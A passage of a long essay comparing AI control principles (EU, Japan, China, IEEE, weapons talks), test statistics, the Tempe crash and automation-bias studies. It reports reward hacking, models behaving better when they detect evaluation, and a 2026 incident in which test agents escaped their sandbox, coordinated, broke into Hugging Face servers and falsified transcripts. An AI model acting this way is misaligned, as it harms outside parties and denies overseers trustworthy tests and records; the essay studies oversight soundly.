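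The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the procedure, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The vote was not binding. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the Commission to propose a directive, and the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons. Members justified the request partly by saying that other countries, including Japan, were considering "regulatory action" or had already taken some, although Japan's ministry was then preparing guidelines meant to avoid regulation.

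Parliament's proposal and the Japanese principle also cover different systems. Parliament proposed to define a smart robot as something with at least a minor physical body, and made the ability to learn optional. A chatbot that learns from its users has no body, so it falls outside Parliament's definition, but the Japanese principle covers it. A robot arm with fixed programming may meet Parliament's definition and fall outside the Japanese principle.

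### What "controllable" means in Chinese policy

On 20 July 2017, eight days before the final Japanese guidelines, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In it, the government promised to ensure the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. Here "controllable" describes the development of AI as a whole, so the government could achieve this by keeping its ability to inspect, steer and restrict the industry, whether or not people can stop a particular machine.

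Chinese officials already used "controllable" in another sense. One aim of the National Security Law of 2015 is to make core network and information technologies "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Foreign technology companies objected that year to banking rules containing the same phrase because they expected the rules to shut them out of the market. A related phrase, 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", makes it clearer that the purpose is to prevent foreign suppliers from cutting China off. Translation adds to the confusion because 安全 means both "safe" and "secure".

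A delivery robot built from Chinese chips and software is controllable in this national sense even if it has no stop switch, while an imported robot with one is not, because its foreign maker could withhold software updates.

Later Chinese texts also contain the sense of human control. In 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published governance principles under which AI systems should become steadily more transparent, reliable and controllable. Under the committee's more specific ethical norms of 2021, people should be able to withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt the system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. This is as ambitious as the European Parliament's "at all times", and it gives people in general the power to halt a system.

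China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revision added a principle on trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control. The framework is guidance for developers and users and has no penalties of its own.

The national sense of "controllable" is still in use. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and basic software. He also called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and only this second phrase concerns whether a person can stop a machine.

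### The texts side by side

The IEEE document appears twice in the table because its committee on weapons took a much harder line than its colleagues.

| Text | What people should control | Who has control | Who bears the duty | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference toward AI Network Society, July 2017 | AI systems that can connect to a network | humans or other trustworthy AI | developers | "should pay attention to"; non-binding |
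| IEEE, chapter on general AI | a system's operation and design | its operators | AI research teams | "recommend"; a draft for comment |
| IEEE, chapter on weapons | individual attacks | a human commander or operator | engineers and their organisations | "must"; a breach is unethical, not illegal |
| Future of Life Institute, principle 16 | the delegation of decisions | humans | nobody named | "should" |
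| Future of Life Institute, principle 17 | the power that comes from controlling advanced AI | nobody named | by implication, those who hold it | "should" |
| Future of Life Institute, principle 22 | self-improving and self-copying systems | nobody named | nobody named | "must" |
| European Parliament, resolution | intelligent machines, at all times | humans | nobody named | "guarantee"; no legal force |
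| European Parliament, designers' licence | robots, through kill switches | nobody named | designers | "should"; voluntary |
| China's State Council, 2017 plan | the development of AI | by implication, the state | government bodies | "ensure"; government policy |

In the documents on civilian AI, the strongest verbs tend to go with the vaguest duties. Parliament wanted a guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, but it did not name anyone who had to give it, so it is hard to think of anyone to complain to if that control is missing. Principle 22 uses "must" but does not name anyone either. The Japanese verb is about the weakest in the table, but a customer at least knows whom to ask about shutdown.

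### Human control of weapons

Weapons were the only field where governments were already negotiating about human control. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its member states have held discussions in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

Article 36, a small British organisation, began to campaign for "meaningful human control" over weapons in 2013. It argued from two premises that it expected nearly everyone to accept. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack. Article 36 concluded that control must require more than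 pressing a button, and it wanted states to negotiate the standard. It proposed that the weapon should be predictable and reliable, that the user should have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, that she should be able to act in time, and that someone should be accountable.

IEEE's weapons committee showed how quickly human control becomes difficult in practice. If a weapon requests permission to fire and the operator answers within a second, she probably knows what she is permitting. If she takes several minutes, the situation may have changed. She could check again, but that adds to her work at a critical moment. The weapon could judge whether too much has changed, but then it would be making the decision she was there to make. It is also often unclear whether her permission covers one shot or an indefinite attack.

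Armies already use defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which detect and intercept incoming missiles within seconds. Their operators can do little except decide when to switch them off. The IEEE committee accepted defensive weapons against objects, but it wanted a human operator to control the critical functions of any weapon used against people. It also asked for tamper-proof records of who authorised what, and it wanted the hardware that enforces the operator's consent to be built into the weapon, because an army could easily remove a separate part and let the weapon run by itself.

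The third informal meeting of experts took place in Geneva in April 2016, about two weeks before the ministers met in Takamatsu. Many delegations supported meaningful human control or something like it. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. The difference matters because a commander can exercise judgment by setting a weapon's limits in advance, without controlling each attack. Critics reasonably objected that "meaningful" is too vague for a treaty, although "appropriate" is just as vague. The experts recommended that states consider setting up a formal group of governmental experts. The states did so in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017.

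In 2019 the states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and a responsible chain of human command must operate the weapons. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" instead of "meaningful human control", and this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could therefore argue that careful testing before deployment is enough, which Article 36 wanted to rule out.

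As of October 2026 the talks have not produced a treaty. Since 2023 the group's task has been to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding. Drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that includes both of the rival terms. The group reports to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due in November 2026. Further action has wide support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that also set up consultations in New York. But the Geneva talks require consensus, so a single state can block a treaty that nearly all the others want.

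### Two conditions for meaningful control

Diplomats could not agree on what "meaningful" meant, but two philosophers in Delft, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. On that theory, a person controls what she does if her decisions respond to reasons and the way she makes them is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

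- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

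Suppose a grocery robot comes upon a man who has collapsed on the pavement. A paramedic is kneeling beside him, with an oxygen tube running across the ground. The robot's software classes everything in front of it as obstacles, finds a gap and drives over the tube. An operator is watching and has a working stop command, but this takes only two seconds and she does not realise what is about to happen.

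The robot fails the tracking condition. Everyone who designed it or put it on the street would agree that groceries can wait for a medical emergency, yet the robot would have driven the same way past a stack of boxes. The operator's presence does not help, because that reason had no effect on what the robot did.

The tracing condition depends on the people who designed, ordered and operated the robot. Suppose the engineer knew that the software could not recognise an emergency, but assumed the operators would deal with it. The operator had a two-hour briefing and was never told about this limitation. The manager who ordered the robots had not read the engineer's notes. Nobody both understood the danger and expected to be held responsible for it, so this condition fails as well.

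The firm could fix either problem without fixing the other. If the manager reads the notes, accepts responsibility and sends the robots out anyway, people will know whom to blame, but the next robot will still drive over the tube. If the engineers teach the robot to stop well short of anyone lying on the ground, it will do the right thing in this situation with nobody at the console. On this account, an attentive operator is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. In the Japanese guidelines, by contrast, control depends on whether a person or a trustworthy AI can step in.

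One difficulty is deciding whose reasons count, since the word "relevant" does not specify this. The firm wants fast deliveries, the pedestrians want a clear pavement, and a robot cannot fully respond to both. Tracking is also hard to verify. A robot that seems to have learned to stop for people on the ground may have learned to stop for the bright jackets worn by the actors in the trials. Engineers will not find every such mistake in advance, so even a firm that takes both conditions seriously should keep the stop switch.

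### Counting principles

By 2019 there were so many lists of AI principles that researchers began to count what was in them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, identified 47 principles in 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, campaigners and others, and grouped them into eight themes. "Human control of technology" appeared in 25 of the documents (69 per cent), the joint lowest figure among the themes, while fairness appeared in all 36. Fjeld pointed to "such a convergence around general themes" in the Berkman Klein Center interview *Can AI be virtuous* (2020).

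In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena sorted the ethical terms in 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Human control is not one of the eleven. The closest is probably "freedom and autonomy", which appears in 34 documents and includes consent, choice and self-determination.

Human control appears in about two-thirds of AI guidelines under one team's categories and is not a separate principle under the other's. Fjeld and colleagues counted a document under human control if it contained any of three principles: that a person can review an automated decision, that people can opt out of such decisions, or that humans control the technology more generally. A document that calls for a right to have a bank employee review a refused loan therefore counts the same as one that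 calls for an off switch.

Counts of this kind also don't measure the strength of the wording, so the European Parliament's "guarantee" and the Japanese "pay attention to" would count equally. The documents are not independent of each other either. The Japanese guidelines cite a research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind Asilomar, and both the Japanese guidelines and the IEEE document cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Agreement among several documents may mean that many people reached the same view independently, or that they had read the same few papers.

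Jobin and colleagues also included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they could count a Chinese or Japanese text only if someone had translated it. The translator of a Chinese text would already have had to choose between "safe" and "secure".

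## Testing control in closed spaces before release

A principle of human control is of little use unless someone can check whether a system satisfies it. The Conference toward AI Network Society recommended tests before release under its principles of safety, security and controllability, so much of its approach depends on how much such tests can establish.

### A cleaning robot that passes verification

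*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the agenda that the Conference cited, distinguishes verification from validation with two questions for the developer: "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the same two questions, so the meaning of the two terms has hardly changed.

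The difference is easiest to see in a robot that cleans offices, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use to illustrate several kinds of accident. Suppose a developer builds and tests one as follows:

1. She wants a clean office. The robot cannot measure that directly, so she rewards it for seeing no messes through its camera.
2. She writes a specification: within thirty minutes of the start, the number of messes in the camera image must fall to zero and stay there.
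3. She verifies the robot by running it in fifty rooms and comparing its log with the specification. The count reaches zero in time in every room, so the robot passes.
4. She validates it by walking into the rooms. The coffee is still on the floor. The robot has learned to close its eyes, and a covered camera sees no messes.

The log is accurate and the robot does exactly what the specification requires. This is reward hacking, and the developer could have repeated step 3 for a year without finding it.

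A better specification solves only part of the problem. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. They recommend a requirement for how clean the floor is, not how much dirt the robot collects. The advice is sound, but the office robot already had roughly that kind of requirement. Its problem came from the camera, because a robot can know the state of a floor only through an imperfect sensor. If the developer moves the camera to the ceiling, the robot can't blind it as easily, but it might cover the coffee with something opaque.

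Russell and colleagues also write that verification can prove that a system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. A system with such a proof can still fail if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. A delivery robot that provably brakes within two metres on dry pavement may slide further in the rain. The cleaning robot has the wrong requirement, and no proof will reveal this because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

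A reward that looks nearly right can still lead a robot to make the wrong choice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot's reward only counts rooms. The robot will therefore choose the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen, worth 3. In this example, a reward can be hacked exactly when it reverses the owner's ranking of some two sets of rooms. If the kitchen were worth 2, counting rooms would never reverse that ranking, and the crude reward would do no harm. A developer can check this for three rooms with known values, but not for a city street, where nobody has a complete list of what matters.

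Reward hacking weakens control even when the stop switch works. The operator of the cleaning robot can halt it whenever she likes, but her screen shows fifty clean rooms, so she sees no reason to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training by reward, therefore advises developers to log real measures of the task separately from the reward. For the cleaning robot, these could be the results of a person's inspections. Amodei and colleagues point out that a person who spent hours examining each result would catch many such tricks, but that developers cannot do this for every training example and instead use signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

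### What a thousand clean runs prove

If the developer pays for the inspections and a person finds the room clean after each of 1,000 runs, the result is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds.

Call the robot's true failure rate p. If the runs are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent:

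(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A million uses could still produce up to about 3,000 failures, though the true number may be far lower or even zero. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure. If each test delivery by a grocery robot takes ten minutes, one robot working day and night would need 57 years to complete them, and a hundred robots would need about seven months.

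Only runs that somebody has validated count towards n. If the log shows 1,000 clean rooms but a person has checked only thirty of them, the developer has a bound of about 10 per cent on the rate of the failures she cares about. A single failure in 1,000 validated runs raises the bound to about 4.7 in a thousand. Strictly, the count should start again once she repairs the fault, because the repaired robot is a different robot from the one that completed the 999 good runs.

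The calculation also leaves out how serious each failure is. A failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if the robot misses a coffee stain, but not if it ignores a stop command in front of a child. When a failure could cause irreversible harm, a developer can rarely run enough tests to rely on testing alone.

### When the test runs are a poor guide

The bound applies to later use only if the failure rate is the same there as in the tests. For example, Amodei and colleagues note that what a robot learns from cleaning an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. More office tests would tighten the bound but make it no more relevant to factories. The December 2016 issues paper for the reorganised AIネットワーク化検討会議 raised the related danger of function creep, in which people use a system for something its designers did not foresee. It also suggested that developers might need special measures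 when moving a system from a closed space into ordinary society, where unexpected things happen. The 2017 comment on controllability includes neither point.

Learning after release causes a similar problem. A delivery robot that adjusts itself after every trip gradually becomes a system that nobody has tested, and its record describes an earlier version. The developer can freeze the software and test each update before sending it out, but then the robot stops learning on the street, and the customer may have bought it for that ability.

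Tests of single robots may also fail to predict how a group will behave. In the same issues paper, a panel member, Kurihara, warned that a system of many simple interacting parts, such as a swarm, can behave very differently from each of its parts. Even after a thousand solo deliveries, the firm will not know what happens when twenty of its robots meet at one crossing. Kurihara suggested testing AI in a miniature world, which he called an "AI ranch", or in a simulation.

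A more recent difficulty is that a system may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that they had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. So part of the improvement may disappear when a model takes its situation to be real.

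Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests, but in 900 of them only because it recognises that it is being tested. Only the other 100 runs are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The developer usually cannot tell which runs those are, since a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. Setting traps has the same weakness. Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", vulnerabilities that a developer plants and monitors so that she can stop a system that exploits one. They added that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

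Using real software, data and connections makes tests more like real life, but each connection also makes the test space less closed.

### The test spaces of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents try to exploit flaws in software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models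 and datasets.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

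Hugging Face had no part in the test and no way of knowing about it. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation on 20 July, a week after most of the damage had occurred.

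This closed space had never been completely closed. The agents needed to install software for their tasks, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI had tested this setup and considered it secure, but the service had flaws that nobody there knew about. The stricter definition of December 2016 required measures to block influence in both directions, so a shared service with a route to the outside should have raised doubts from the start.

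For about six weeks, OpenAI had evidence that its test space leaked, but the people who decided to continue testing did not know all of it. In a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. One internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July, a security team repaired the service after an outage and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling the repair did not know of the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others.

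### A test that rewarded the wrong thing

The ExploitGym evaluation had a validation problem. It contains 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents could pass only by cheating. OpenAI had wanted to measure skill at exploiting particular pieces of software, but the evaluation partly measured persistence at getting round the rules.

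The two reports describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The accounts partly overlap, because OpenAI also reports that many agents already had the right answer and continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the agents attacked a real company for no gain in score. The remaining difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

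Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. This is more serious than the low figure suggests, because developers consult transcripts to decide whether a run was clean.

The messages also undermine the 3/n bound, which requires independent runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others. If 1,200 robots can copy one another's mistakes, testing them may be closer to a single trial than to 1,200. Kurihara's warning about swarms fits this case well, although he made it ten years earlier about much simpler systems.

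The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people can read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The main figures, such as the 1,200 participants, are still probably of the right order of magnitude. The investigators' remit did not cover the earlier leaks in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of these.

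OpenAI's case is not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without the total number of test runs.

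### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the internal model that had driven most of the attack. The company began building more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access, so that a model should need more than one breach to reach the outside. It also began to require automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. Such monitors existed in July, but OpenAI had not applied them to this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

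OpenAI also changed the incentives. In new training, its graders reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so an agent can now do well on an impossible task by giving up. But a model might learn to earn this reward by declaring difficult tasks broken to avoid the work, so somebody will have to validate this change too.

OpenAI also now has clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. When staff receive the most severe kind of alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false, a rule that does not appear in the 2017 guidelines.

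OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff hardened the research systems and tested their security. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI said the work came at significant cost and delayed its research. The wording "pay attention to" would not have required this much, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

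These changes may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. It added that, according to researchers, better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Whether closed spaces should remain exempt

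The 2017 guidelines are not binding, so OpenAI would have faced no penalty under them. But its evaluation is a useful test of their exemption for secure closed spaces, because in early July 2026 OpenAI could have claimed in good faith that its space was secure. A developer in this position may not learn that the exemption did not apply until agents have reached someone else's servers.

The guidelines consider only whether a developer has a secure laboratory. The Conference had reason to be more careful, because both papers it cited on testing contain warnings. Russell and colleagues treat the containment of AI systems as an open research question. They suggest that if containment in general proves too difficult, developers might do better to design a system and its container together. Amodei and colleagues recommend a sandbox to separate an agent from its reward signal, but warn that engineers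 cannot expect such measures to catch every bug.

There is still a good case for the exemption. A doctoral student who trains a small network on a computer with no outside connection poses almost no risk to anyone else, and extra duties would take up her time for no benefit. The December 2016 officials reasoned similarly. They judged the risk outside a properly isolated space to be relatively low, and they gave weight to academic freedom. And if testing a system brought the same obligations as releasing it, some firms would test less, and customers would find the faults those firms missed.

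Developers can monitor a model inside the test space without spoiling the test. To measure its full abilities, they only have to remove the safeguards that hold it back, and they can still watch what it does. OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards in its evaluations to learn what its models could do. After the incident, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. If this figure, which is OpenAI's own and comes from a single evaluation, is roughly right, the supposedly low-risk testing stage was far more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI's new monitoring rule suggests that it sees no conflict between measuring a model's full abilities and monitoring it.

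The exemption should therefore depend on whether the system is really isolated and what it can do. The student's unconnected computer would qualify without any paperwork. A company testing agents that can find unknown flaws in software should have to show that people have seriously tried to break the barrier, and should lose the exemption at the first sign of a leak. OpenAI would have lost it in May. Outsiders would also need to hear about such leaks. That is a good reason to adopt METR's proposal that companies log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation.

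## Supervision by people and by other AI systems

Tests before release cannot find every fault, so somebody has to watch a system once it is in use. The Conference toward AI Network Society wanted developers to consider whether such supervision is effective, but did not explain what makes it effective.

The operator who watches a delivery robot needs to know what it is doing and what it is about to do. She has to understand it well enough to tell a harmless oddity from the start of an accident. She also needs time to act, the authority to stop the robot without asking her manager, and a reason to use that authority, since a halted robot delivers nothing and she gets no credit for preventing an accident. A firm can grant authority in a job description, but the other four conditions cost money, so it is more tempted to assume they are already met.

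### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls her the first pedestrian in the world to lose her life to a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

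| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discards the record of her movement each time | looking down |
| 1.2 | recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | looks up about a second before impact |
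| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the wheel |

The car was less than four metres from Herzberg when the alert sounded. Uber had designed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave her no signal that an emergency had begun.

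The safety driver had full authority to take the wheel, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system as factors. The car gave her poor information, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen under the street lights. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, enough to prevent the crash.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

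Uber had done little to keep the operator watching the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, who could have reminded the first to pay attention. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

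The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system too little because it usually works. The Parliament Magazine suggested that she had become complacent after just under 20 minutes of automated driving. But she had put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade on the road. She may have learned on earlier trips that the car could cope. The Tempe crash is therefore better evidence about employers who rely on attention without checking it than about the limits of people who are trying to pay attention.

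When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also began phasing out the one-second delay.

### Why reliable machines are harder to watch

Psychologists had studied this problem for decades before Tempe, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or to follow advice that is wrong. Both experts and beginners make these errors, and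 so do teams, so a second operator helps less than one might hope. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Suppose a delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 road crossings, and its operator watches one crossing every two minutes. She will see a mistake about once in four working weeks. If the maker makes such mistakes ten times rarer, she will see one about every ten months, and by then she may well have stopped paying attention.

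The better robot is probably still safer. If the operator caught 80 per cent of the old robot's mistakes, one crossing in 25,000 ended badly. If she catches only 20 per cent of the new robot's rarer mistakes, one in 62,500 does. But a firm that assumed she would still catch 80 per cent would expect one in 250,000. It would underestimate the risk by a factor of four, as would regulators and insurers who relied on its estimate.

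### Professionals and a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals who see an AI's output and make the final decision correct the AI when it discriminates (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". To simulate work, each added up sums for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, each received money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

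Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair AI and a third had advice from a generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

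The warning did not visibly change how much people relied on the advice, since they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

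Yet the professionals did not trust either AI very much. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. That label is fair for individual choices, but it may be too reassuring, because the advice the professionals did accept was still enough to turn the group's preference from women to men.

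The participants had been told about the bias and had full authority to overrule the AI's recommendations, but they lacked a reason to. Their pay depended on performance, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the training data (about 92 per cent against 85). Most would have earned more by following every recommendation, including the discriminatory ones. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they represented their employer's perspective, and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

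The professionals took part online for a few euros and did not have to face rejected applicants, so people in a real personnel department might take more care, or come under more pressure. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions. But if the result holds elsewhere, it counts against the idea that the power to intervene is enough. The AI was fully controllable, since the professionals could overrule it in all 12 pairs, but it still led them to discriminate.

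### How users approve the actions of AI agents

Many users of AI agents now supervise the agents' work. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026, in an engineering article on an automatic mode for its coding agent Claude Code, that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. It warned that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention.

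An approval rate of 93 per cent does not by itself prove that users are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. To judge the users, one would have to know how many of the harmful requests they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, is more informative because it follows how users' behaviour changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, which is probably a better use of their attention.

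Interrupting an agent works only for mistakes that people can still correct, because the agent has already started acting. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. Anthropic sells these agents and used its own model to classify the actions, so outside researchers should check the estimate.

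### Green's case against oversight policies

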